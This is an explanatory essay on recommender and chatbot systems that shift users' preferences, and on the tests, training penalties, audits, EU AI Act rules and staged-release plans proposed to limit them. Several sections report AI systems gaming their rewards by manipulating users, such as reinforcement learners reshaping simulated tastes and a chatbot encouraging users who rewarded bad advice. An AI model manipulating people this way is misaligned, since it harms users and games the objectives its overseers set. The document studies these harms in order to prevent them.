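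The white paper discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz that courts should sometimes treat a vendor's system as part of the state, which would require it to respect constitutional rights. A court could ask whether the vendor performs a function that traditionally belongs only to government, whether the state compelled or strongly encouraged its actions, or whether the vendor and public officials are thoroughly entangled. Software that directs police patrols has a good chance of meeting at least one of these tests, while software that ranks videos almost certainly meets none.

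For the feedback loops in policing, this route has a large advantage over a claim for damages, because a resident of the over-patrolled district would not have to prove how ten years of patrols had affected her life. She could ask the force to justify this year's allocation and object that its only evidence was a record its own patrols had produced. The remedy is often weak, though. A court that finds the reasons inadequate may just send the decision back, and the force could then choose the same patrols with a better explanation.

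## Testing and limiting influence before deployment

Courts and regulators mostly act after a system has affected people, and switching it off may not undo the effects. A company therefore has good reason to learn before release how a new policy would change its users. It could try the policy on some of them, but a harmful policy would harm the people in the trial. Engineers can instead predict the effect from simulations or old logs, or train the system so that it gains less from changing people.

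### Simulated users

A simulated user is a program that receives a recommendation and returns a click or a skip. Engineers can test a new policy on a million simulated users overnight and inspect their tastes directly, which nobody can do with a real person. A log of past behaviour can't replace simulated users, because it only records how people reacted to the old recommendations.

A simulator can reveal a harmful effect only if it is able to produce that effect. Suppose a team tests a feed that would make real people anxious on simulated viewers whose tastes never change. The simulated viewers stay calm, so the feed passes, as any other feed would. The researchers who simulated user tampering built such an effect in on purpose, but a company testing for safety doesn't know which effects to build in. If it leaves one out, the feed can pass without any warning that the effect was missing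 from the test.

A simulator is therefore better at finding faults than at ruling them out. One sensible use is to calculate how strong an effect must be before the program exploits it. Suppose a viewer watches an alarming clip for 50 seconds and an ordinary one for 60, but the alarming clip makes her watch the next 20 clips for longer than her usual 60 seconds each. Showing the alarming clip loses 10 seconds of viewing now and gains 1,200 seconds times the percentage increase. If the program doesn't discount later viewing, it chooses the alarming clip once the increase exceeds 0.83%. Few teams could rule out an effect that small without measuring it in real people.

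### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses real people's reactions to recommendations they have already received. Like YouTube's correction, it weights each record by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Suppose a video app's old policy opened each evening with a documentary 10% of the time and a prank video 90% of the time, and the app asked viewers the next morning whether they were glad they had watched. In a log of 1,000 evenings, 80 of the 100 documentary viewers and 360 of the 900 prank viewers said yes, for an overall rate of 44%.

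A proposed policy would open with each clip half the time. Each documentary evening counts $0.5/0.1 = 5$ times, and each prank evening $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ times. The weighted number of glad viewers is $80 \times 5 + 360 \times 0.56 \approx 600$, so the estimate for the new policy is 60%. The company gets this figure without exposing anyone to the new policy. For the method to work, the app must have recorded the old policy's probabilities. The method also fails if something unrecorded influenced both the choice of clip and the viewer's answer.

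Now suppose the proposed policy opens with a live stream 30% of the time and divides the rest equally between documentaries and pranks. The old policy never showed a live stream, so the weight would be $0.3/0$, and the log has no live-stream records to apply it to. The calculation returns 42%, because it counts every live-stream evening as one that nobody was glad about. If an engineer rescales the weights to add up to 1,000, it returns 60%, which is right only if live streams do as well as the other clips on average. Neither figure uses any evidence about live streams, so the log shows only that the answer lies somewhere between 42% and 72%, even before allowing for sampling error. A statistical model could supply an estimate for live streams, but only by extrapolating from other clips.

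The problem is much worse for sequences of decisions because the weights multiply. If the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin, only one history in 1,024 will match a fixed new policy for ten steps, and that history gets a weight of 1,024. In Rawat's small example of 12 four-step histories, one matched to the end, with a weight of 16, and the simplest form of the method estimated the policy's value at 2.97 when the true value was 2.05. The method can't evaluate a year of daily recommendations unless the old and new policies are almost the same.

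A log that includes every action can still lack data on people as a new policy would change them. Rawat simulated a shop whose customers come to expect discounts, so that each discount weakens the effect of later ones. The log came from a randomised trial of all six discount levels. The best policy was to offer no discounts, which would have lowered customers' expectations below almost any level in the log. One standard method ranked six candidate policies no better than chance, with a correlation of −0.04 between estimated and true value. When the log instead combined data from seven past policies, which had led customers to expect different discounts, the correlation rose to 0.70. A company that wants to predict the effect of a calmer feed may likewise need data on people who have used one for some time.

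### Predicting and penalising shifts in preference

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) replace hand-written simulated users with ones learned from logs. They represent a person's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as a list $x$, and define her engagement with the item as $u_t^\top x$. Since nobody can observe $u_t$, they assume that the probability of her choosing an item rises exponentially with her engagement with it.

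A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from what she has seen and chosen so far. Training adjusts the network until these estimates, combined with the choice rule, predict her next click well. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the researchers generate the next recommendations with that policy, sample a click from the model, add both to the user's history, and repeat.

They then need a way to judge the forecast. Instead of defining a bad change, they name a few courses of development that they consider fairly safe and measure how far a policy departs from them. One is that the person's preferences stay as they were at the start. Another is the course they would take under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The distance is

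$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, (u_t^{\pi})^\top x_t^{\pi} - (u_t^{\text{safe}})^\top x_t^{\pi} \,\right],$$

where $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item she chooses under policy $\pi$. It measures how much more she likes what she consumes than she would have liked it had she developed along the safe course. Penalised training rewards engagement as judged by her current preferences, her initial ones, and those she would have had under random recommendations, with equal weight on each.

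The researchers tested the method on simulated people, whose true preferences they could check. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps. In two regions of taste, the simulated people chose more predictably, so a program could increase engagement by moving them there. The table shows total engagement when each program trained on the true simulated users:

| Training | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
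|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning gave people items that suited the tastes it had produced but would not have appealed to them originally. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement, measured by people's current preferences, fell by 30%. The paper describes this drop as slight, though few companies would see it that way.

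The penalty worked almost as well when the program was trained on a learned model of users, which a real company would have to rely on. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating programs. For the unpenalised program in the table, it gave estimated scores of 1.28 by users' initial preferences and 2.05 by their preferences under random recommendations, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the penalised program higher, so it could help a company choose between two candidates. But a company that approved any program with positive scores would have released the unpenalised one.

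The method needs logs from varied policies and a roughly correct choice rule. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a wrong rule, it predicted clicks less accurately. Engineers can check click predictions on real data, so poor predictions can warn them that the rule is wrong. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the setting so that the programs would benefit from manipulating people, and that real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which would take much more data to capture. Random recommendations aren't neutral, since in the simulation they also moved people's tastes, in the opposite direction from the unpenalised programs.

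### Swapping programs between groups of users

Other safeguards aim to stop a program from being rewarded for changing people. Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which trains several programs in separate copies of the environment, one per copy, and moves every program to a different copy after each step. In their prisoner's dilemma, the later reward for a program's cooperation then goes to a rival, so selecting the highest scorers no longer favours cooperation.

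In both small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. However, a population of ten programs with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

A company comparing five feeds could do something similar by dividing users into five groups and rotating the feeds among them daily. If one feed made its viewers more compulsive on Monday, those viewers would be using a different feed on Tuesday. This requires groups that don't influence each other, which is hard to arrange on a social network. Rotation also only makes it harder for a feed to win the comparison by changing people, and doesn't prevent the change itself.

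Context swapping didn't work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the experiment and found that users' interests drifted more slowly at first but further in the end. Swapping had made the recommender more accurate, and a more accurate one shows people the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues add that each program eventually returns to a group it has served before, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

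### Objectives that ignore chosen causal paths

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the objective itself. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately, and suggest political beliefs as an example. Their *path-specific objective* counts an action's effect on reward except where the effect passes through the delicate part. To calculate it, a designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and predicts how the delicate part $Z$ would develop after it. The program then scores every action $a$ as if $Z$ had developed that way:

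$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad U(a, Z_a).$$

A robot fetching an ice cream before it melts illustrates the path-specific objective. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the robot can push him into the river. An ordinary reinforcement learner pushes him. Under the path-specific objective, the robot evaluates every plan as if he were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long route. If he falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short route. Taking advantage of his fall is undesirable in a robot, but a recommender with the same objective could adapt to a hobby a user found for herself without gaining anything by steering her toward it.

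Farquhar and colleagues applied this to the simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as delicate but allowing the system to influence their loyalty to the service. They tried three defaults: interests as they would develop under random recommendations, interests that follow an assumed rule of development, and interests frozen at their starting point. All three reduced drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time.

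The method relies on a causal model that can't be fully established by experiment. A company can show someone a clip and record her later clicks, but it can't let the clip affect those clicks while preventing it from affecting her tastes. Beyond a single step, the designer has to simulate that case, so the method has the same problems as testing on simulated users.

Removing a system's incentive to influence users also doesn't stop it from influencing them. Even random recommendations caused some drift in the simulation, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. The approach is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. If the articles someone finds most interesting would also radicalise her, a recommender trained only to get her next click may radicalise her anyway. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political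 beliefs may be relatively stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason for doubt, because seven weeks of the ranked feed shifted opinions, whether or not the ranking system had any incentive to shift them.

### A limit on the amount of influence

A limit on the change itself would also cover influence that nobody intended. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several constraints that a policy would have to satisfy however much reward it earned. Their *bounded influence* constraint compares a person's preferences $\theta_t$ under the new policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

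$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t.$$

Here $d$ measures distance, $B$ is the total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Whether a system passes depends on the baseline. Suppose a user's interest in politics, on a scale from 0 to 100, would be 40 without a feed, 55 with the present feed and 57 with a new one, and the largest allowed gap is 10. The new feed fails when compared with no feed, a gap of 17, but passes when compared with the present feed, a gap of 2. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies and suggest that it might be a human tutor for an educational system. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people are already on a harmful course, as in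 addiction.

The formula has other weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran want $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the gap at each moment, so a policy could open the whole permitted gap in one step. The sum also counts a gap again at every step. With weekly steps, an interest that opens a 2-point gap for a year uses 104 points of the budget, while a craze that opens a 10-point gap for two weeks uses 20. And because the formula compares averages, it measures no influence when a policy is equally likely to move someone 30 points to the left or to the right. Designers could fix these faults by also limiting the change from one step to the next and by comparing whole distributions. The numbers are harder to choose, and Kanwal and Tran leave $d$, $B$, $\delta_{\max}$ and the baseline open, as decisions that rest partly on values.

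### Control groups and what people endorse later

Every method so far depends on assumptions about how people change, and only observation of real people can check them. The most direct test is a long-term control group. Before moving everyone to a new policy, the company randomly keeps some users on the old one for several months. It then compares the groups on things the feed doesn't record, such as sleep, opinions and interests. Afterwards, it can put both groups on the same feed for a while. Differences in behaviour that disappear came from what the feeds were showing, while those that remain suggest that the people themselves have changed. The comparison works best with new users, because earlier feeds have already affected existing ones.

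Large platforms have enough users to detect small effects. A study needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the one on X. It needs about 13,600 for an effect of 0.034, the size of the covert chatbot's. Both figures assume that everyone stays in the study. If a feed drives away the people it harms most, the remaining users may look well, so the company also has to survey those who leave. Comparing the groups also misses effects that reach both through shared friends and video makers.

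Using a control group can itself be unethical. TikTok reportedly tested changes meant to protect people from repeated harmful content by withholding them from a control group. Withholding an untested feed is much easier to justify than withholding a protection against a known danger.

Companies can also ask people later whether they are glad of how they have changed. One of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, *reflective endorsement*, formalizes this by limiting how dissatisfied a person may be with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end. They do not specify how to measure this dissatisfaction. A survey some weeks later could detect regret that does not show up in clicks, but people would approve of any change that had fully won them over.

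The wording of a survey can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two rates contain the same information. The company could ask both groups the same question and show the control group what the new policy recommended to similar users. If both groups would welcome those recommendations, the case for the policy is strong. If only the exposed users would, they may have learned to appreciate something good that takes experience to enjoy, or they may have become like Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist.

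### Users who resist recommendations

People can also limit a system's influence themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites a survey in which users said they adapt their behaviour to recommendation algorithms. This makes testing harder, because a model trained on past clicks may fail once people change how they click.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model someone who clicks less often whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it began. After a click, her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her neighbours' opinions and the recommendation. If she doesn't click, the average leaves out the recommendation. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would move her opinion further than she tolerates, her probability of clicking eventually falls to zero.

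In one simulation, everyone starts at −1 and the platform always recommends content at 1. The model's formulas imply that people who always click end up at about 0.11, and someone who clicks 90% of the time at about 0.02. The user who resists avoids most of the shift but still moves by 0.22, to −0.78, because her neighbours keep clicking and she keeps listening to them.

This is a weak safeguard for a company to rely on. The user protects herself by giving up the recommendations completely, which she prefers only if she cares enough about keeping her opinion relative to enjoying the content. The model also assumes that she remembers her original opinion and notices how far it has moved. Someone whose feed has gradually led her to follow different accounts may not notice the change.

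### Would these limits block good changes?

The most serious objection to limiting influence in these ways is that people need to change. A system that kept everyone close to a baseline would prevent them from outgrowing a prejudice or discovering music they love. Carroll and colleagues conceded in 2022 that their penalty would discourage some harmless policies, because no list of safe changes is complete. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

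The objection is strongest against limits on the change itself. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a program's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them the same, and is often better. A path-specific objective leaves users free to change through good arguments, friends or the content they happen to see.

But removing the app's incentive to cultivate a compulsion also removes its incentive to cultivate an interest. In the earlier example, the app chose the first episode of a series over a prank, by 125.5 to 94.2, because the episode gave the viewer a taste for more. If the objective ignores her new taste and counts the next two clips at the usual 20 seconds each, the episode scores only $40 + 18 + 16.2 = 74.2$, and the app plays the prank.

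The objection is therefore right about a uniform limit, but it doesn't justify having none. When someone asks a tutoring program to help her learn Spanish, the program can earn reward for her progress in Spanish while a limit still applies to its influence on her politics. Users of a general video feed have made no such request. If the feed misses a chance to interest someone in a series, she loses little, since she can still hear about it from a friend, whereas a compulsion may persist after the feed changes. It makes sense to be stricter with the feed, and Kanwal and Tran likewise argue that requirements should increase with a system's influence.

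A company can also use a measure of influence as a warning without training against it. Carroll and colleagues suggest investigating policies that depart far from the safe courses. This avoids automatically blocking good changes, such as teaching people to cook, but someone then has to decide which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that this is possible, because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count. But a friend usually knows the person well and can't change millions of others with the same decision, as a company can. For a therapy chatbot, where leaving people as they are can be the worst outcome, that decision should be based on trials that measure patients' health.

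## Documentation, review and staged release

A company that has tested a new feed on real people knows how that version affected them. If the feed keeps learning after release, the version people use six months later may behave differently, and nobody has tested it. Researchers and regulators have proposed safeguards, including documents that are updated as the system changes, approvals that cover future updates, and release in stages. Critics can object to all of them on the grounds that documents don't bind anyone and slow harms appear only after approval.

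### What a Reward Report contains

The usual document for a machine-learning model is a *model card*, a short account of what the trained model is for and how well it performs. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons even a series of model cards would not be enough for a system that keeps changing. Successive updates can undo earlier efforts to prevent harm. A model card doesn't explain why the designers chose a learning algorithm or what evidence would change their minds. And a company can change the model without changing the interface, so users may not know that the card is out of date.

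They propose a *Reward Report* with six parts. To show how it works, they filled one in for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with feedback from its users. They worked from public documents and corresponded with Meta's designers:

| Part | What it records | Example for BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Meta AI, with no single contact for feedback |
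| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known ways of gaming the reward | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and safety checks, with no settled priority among several possible goals |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system and how they can contest its decisions | Users can vote a reply down or post on the project's code page |
| Implementation | How the reward, data and retraining work, and which effects the design leaves out | Meta will retrain the model on users' conversations but has given no timetable |
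| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far to trust them | Paid testers held conversations of only 15 messages |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, which events would force a revision, and a log of changes | No schedule, no specified triggers, and no changes by January 2023 |

The entry on evaluation is the most useful. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 4% of the larger model's replies and flagged just over 1% as off-topic. Gilbert and colleagues point out that if people vote only on exceptional replies, the chatbot may be much less helpful than the votes suggest, and training on those votes could make it harder to improve. The entry on the chatbot's environment is much weaker. It should cover which effects on the world the designers considered and which they left out, but it records only that people use the chatbot online, on personal computers. A company could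 fill in the form this way without thinking about whether its chatbot changes people.

Gilbert and colleagues consider the log of changes the main difference from other documents. BlenderBot 3 had no changes to log, so a better illustration is their invented history of a program that smooths traffic at a motorway exit in California. In it, the program earns less reward on the road than in simulation. The designers can tell that something is wrong because they had written down what they expected, and the shortfall triggers a technical review. The reviewers find that the program plans over too short a stretch of road for stop-and-go traffic to develop. After consulting the state's transport agency, the designers extend the stretch from 500 to 800 metres.

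The paper's other two examples cover a game-playing program and a film recommender. The researchers wrote all four, with Meta's help on one. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) presents such examples as illustrations for practitioners to build on. The examples therefore don't show that Meta or any other organisation keeps Reward Reports on its own products.

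A Reward Report can't force a company to do anything, and designers face no penalty for naming no triggers. But the template allows strong triggers, such as a safety metric crossing a set limit or a group of affected people having the power to demand an audit, and a law or contract could attach consequences to them. The report also suits slow harms better than a one-off assessment does, because its authors are supposed to return to it. That helps only if someone measures the harm itself, such as lost sleep, which a log of watch time doesn't record.

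### Assessing people and systems together

An *algorithmic impact assessment* examines a system's likely effects before an organisation builds or buys it. Canada's government requires one when it buys such systems. Gilbert and colleagues object that these assessments assume a public agency is buying from a vendor, and that they focus on the purchase. For example, a traffic program that passed one would need no further review if its designers later changed how far ahead it planned.

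Matias and Wright (2022) argue in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* that an assessment will fail if it examines only the software, because people and software adapt to each other. In 2012, for example, Instagram restricted searches for content about self-harm and eating disorders, but people who promoted such content adapted and became more popular. A reviewer who checked only the new search rules could easily have approved them.

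Changing what people do is sometimes easier than changing an algorithm. Matias and Wright describe an experiment in which a Reddit community learned how to keep the site's ranking algorithm from promoting harmful content without altering the software. They conclude that assessors need field experiments, which should have public consent and careful oversight and involve as few people as possible.

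Adaptive algorithms can be tested for bias, although Matias and Wright argue that they can't because they work like mirrors. A bank can compare today's error rates for two groups of applicants. The result goes out of date as the system and the applicants change, which is a reason to repeat the test. Matias and Wright are more convincing when they report that scientists could not yet reliably predict which changes to an adaptive system would help. The later experiment on X measured a feed's effect on opinions, but only once the feed was in use.

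They also want the people a system affects to be equal partners in assessing it. In Chicago, police software ranked people partly by their contact with the police, and officers who followed the ranking created more contact. Residents had to force the city to listen, and it ended the programme in 2020 after years of lawsuits, critical research and public pressure. People who lived with the patrols could have explained early on that a police stop may reveal more about where officers go than about the person stopped.

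Participation is harder to organise for a feed with millions of users. A random panel of 50 has a 36% chance of including nobody from a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of users. A company would therefore have to recruit some members from vulnerable groups deliberately, such as people who sleep badly. It would also have to include people who don't use the app. The company can ignore the panel's advice unless the panel has the power to delay a release.

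### The EU AI Act on manipulation and feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and two of its articles bear directly on systems that change people. Article 5 bans certain kinds of manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a violation has to meet four conditions:

1. A company or other organisation puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
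2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour substantially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission considers the ban to cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude anything a program learned by itself. It mentions that manipulation can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, as happened when the chatbot of Williams and colleagues learned to encourage the few simulated users who rewarded bad advice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also interprets the ban as applying without any intention to manipulate.

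Article 5 also deals with slow harm better than one might expect. The Commission recognises that psychological harm may accumulate without being immediately apparent, and regulators can act before harm occurs if it is reasonably likely. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

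The ban is narrow, though, and leaves out lawful persuasion, as well as manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. X's ranked feed shifted users' opinions, but a regulator would struggle to show that it impaired their ability to decide, or that the shift significantly harmed them. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is a game that learns which unpredictable rewards will keep each child playing. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, so a lonely adult whose feed fills with videos about loneliness would have to rely on the first ban.

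Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to minimise the risk that biased outputs will affect the data the system later works with, and to counteract any feedback loop that remains. This would cover a lender's system whose refusals determine which borrowers appear in its next training data. The requirement applies only to systems the act classifies as high-risk, which include credit scoring but not general video feeds.

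Even for high-risk systems, the article addresses biased data more than changes in the people who use them. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret its robustness and cybersecurity requirements as calling for resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify shortcomings in the provisions. A system that works as designed can make its users more compulsive without any such disruption.

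Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union amended the act's timetable in July 2026:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans in Article 5 on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Feedback loops (Article 15) in listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
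| Feedback loops (Article 15) in AI that falls under EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender could release a model before December 2027, let it retrain on new data for years, and argue that its design had never changed. The argument might fail, but the idea of a fixed design is a poor fit for a system that learns.

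### Approving future changes in advance

American medical regulation has a more practical way of handling updates. Manufacturers normally need separate authorisation for each significant change to a device, which is awkward for software they want to retrain regularly. They can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* in their application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes the agency's final guidance on these plans, published in December 2024. A newer version followed in August 2025.

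The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Other changes may still need one, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which do.

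The plan for a hypothetical program that finds broken wrists on X-rays might allow retraining every three months on images from new hospitals. The manufacturer would test each version on 5,000 images never used for training, and release it only if it found at least 95% of the fractures. A version that also diagnosed arthritis would need a new application.

A manufacturer's plan has force because legislation requires authorisation, and the change would be forbidden without the plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan loses the exemption and may be selling an unauthorised device. This is so even though FDA guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", as the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency. A video company can already change its feed whenever it likes, so a voluntary plan offers it no comparable benefit.

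The method also works better for software that reads X-rays than for feeds. The software's output doesn't affect whether a wrist is broken, so the manufacturer can use the same test images for years. A feed, however, can change the people whose reactions are used to test it. If viewers grow used to alarming clips, their old reactions become a poor guide to how the next version will affect them. A change plan for a feed therefore needs regular new measurements of people, including some who have not used the feed before.

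### Staged release, thresholds and outside audit

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a few users, checks the results, and adds more users if the results are good. A *stopping threshold* is a result that the company agrees in advance is a reason to pause. Managers who see rising use will find it easy to explain away bad news, as managers at OpenAI did when they released a flattering version of GPT-4o despite testers' unease. A stopping threshold makes this harder because the managers have already written down what counts as bad news.

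Small early stages of a release can miss rare harms. If a new policy seriously harms one user in 10,000, a group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including someone who is harmed, and a group of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Even then, the company must recognise the harm and connect it with the feed.

A staged release can protect most users from a slow harm if the first group stays far enough ahead for the company to detect the harm and act. This lead can be shorter than the time the harm takes to develop. Suppose a company releases a new feed to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with two weeks between steps. Everyone has the feed after four weeks, so a harm that takes six months to appear will reach them all. If the first group instead stays nine months ahead of everyone else, a harm that takes two years to appear will show up in that group when other users have had the feed for only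 fifteen months. The company then has nine months to confirm the finding and withdraw the feed.

This works only if the company keeps a comparison group on the old feed for the full two years. It works less well when harm builds up gradually, because other users will already have suffered part of it. If the feed keeps learning, later users will also get slightly different versions from those the first group got.

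Some harms need a faster response. Matias and Wright describe the "circuit breakers" that limit or halt stock trading when prices become volatile. A platform could similarly stop promoting a clip whose views double every few minutes until a person has reviewed it. This could stop a rumour or a stolen photograph from spreading, but it would not address slow harms, such as viewers losing a few minutes of sleep each month.

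If a company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, outsiders have little reason to trust the result. Matias and Wright report that companies rarely evaluate their policies or publish what they find. An outside auditor would need the right to publish its findings and access to the raw measurements, including those for people who left the app. An annual audit of a feed that retrains every day would examine only one of 365 versions, so the auditor should also have continuous access to the main measures. An auditor whom the company can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator could appoint the auditor and charge the company for the audit.

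### A release plan for the video app

Suppose the clip app has a million users, and its designers want to extend its horizon from one evening to one month. The program would then gain more from forming users' habits, good or bad. The designers have found no problem in simulations or old logs, and an ethics board has approved a trial with people who consent.

The designers first write a Reward Report. They expect the change to raise watch time by 2%, because viewers will find series they like, and to leave viewers' sleep unchanged. They name compulsive late-night viewing as the main risk and explain why they rejected letting viewers choose series from a menu instead.

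The next document is a change plan modelled on the FDA's. It allows the program to retrain every day on new reactions, but the company needs a fresh review before it changes the reward, the horizon or the data, or adds a new kind of action such as notifications. These rules don't limit what the program learns, so the plan also covers its behaviour. If clips that break off before the ending become a fifth more common than in the approved version, the company must review the feed again as a new version.

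The release then has four stages:

| Stage | Who gets the new feed | Duration | Reason to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 adult volunteers, compared with 1,000 on the old feed | One month | Average sleep is ten minutes shorter than in the comparison group |
| 2 | 15,000 consenting new users, compared with 15,000 on the old feed | Six months | The share sleeping under five hours is half a percentage point higher than in the comparison group |
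| 3 | Everyone in a fifth of towns, apart from the comparison group | Three months | The same increase, compared with other towns |
| 4 | Everyone except the 15,000 in the comparison group | One year, renewable | The stage 2 threshold, or a request from the user panel |

The second stage is meant to protect minorities. Suppose 5% of users normally sleep less than five hours, and the new feed would raise that to 6%. In a full release, 10,000 more people would sleep that little. A standard statistical test on the first stage's data would detect this increase only about one time in six, because the stage is too small. In the second stage, the increase affects about 150 people, and a single check against the threshold detects it 97% of the time. The same check would pause a harmless feed about 2% of the time. With monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in six months is at most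 14%. That is reasonable, since a false alarm delays the company by a few weeks.

These figures assume that people answer honestly and that the company also surveys those who delete the app, which the auditor checks.

The third stage covers whole towns because friends influence each other. It is a weaker test of how video makers respond, because most publish for viewers everywhere and have little incentive to adapt to a feed that a fifth of their audience uses. Their full response will come in the fourth stage, and it will also reach the comparison group. The company can still compare new clips with those from before the release, though other trends will make the result harder to interpret.

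When the fourth stage starts, the people who joined in the second have used the new feed for nine months. They stay nine months ahead of the people who join in the fourth, so the company can notice slower harms in the earlier group first. If a threshold is crossed, the company restores the old feed and tells the affected users why. It also offers to unfollow the accounts they began following during the trial, because those accounts could prolong the new feed's influence.

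To make its own plan harder to ignore, the company publishes the thresholds before the first stage and programs the release software to restore the old feed automatically when the figures cross one. Managers can override this only with written reasons, which the auditor may publish. The software also restores the old feed after a year unless the auditor and the user panel agree to a renewal. The new feed therefore stops unless someone approves it, and a similar requirement gives the FDA's plans their force. Publishing the thresholds also gives consumer authorities a promise to enforce, and a regulator acting under the Digital Services Act could ask why a large platform had no such plan. Without a law that requires one, the companies most likely to adopt this plan are those already concerned about their users' sleep.
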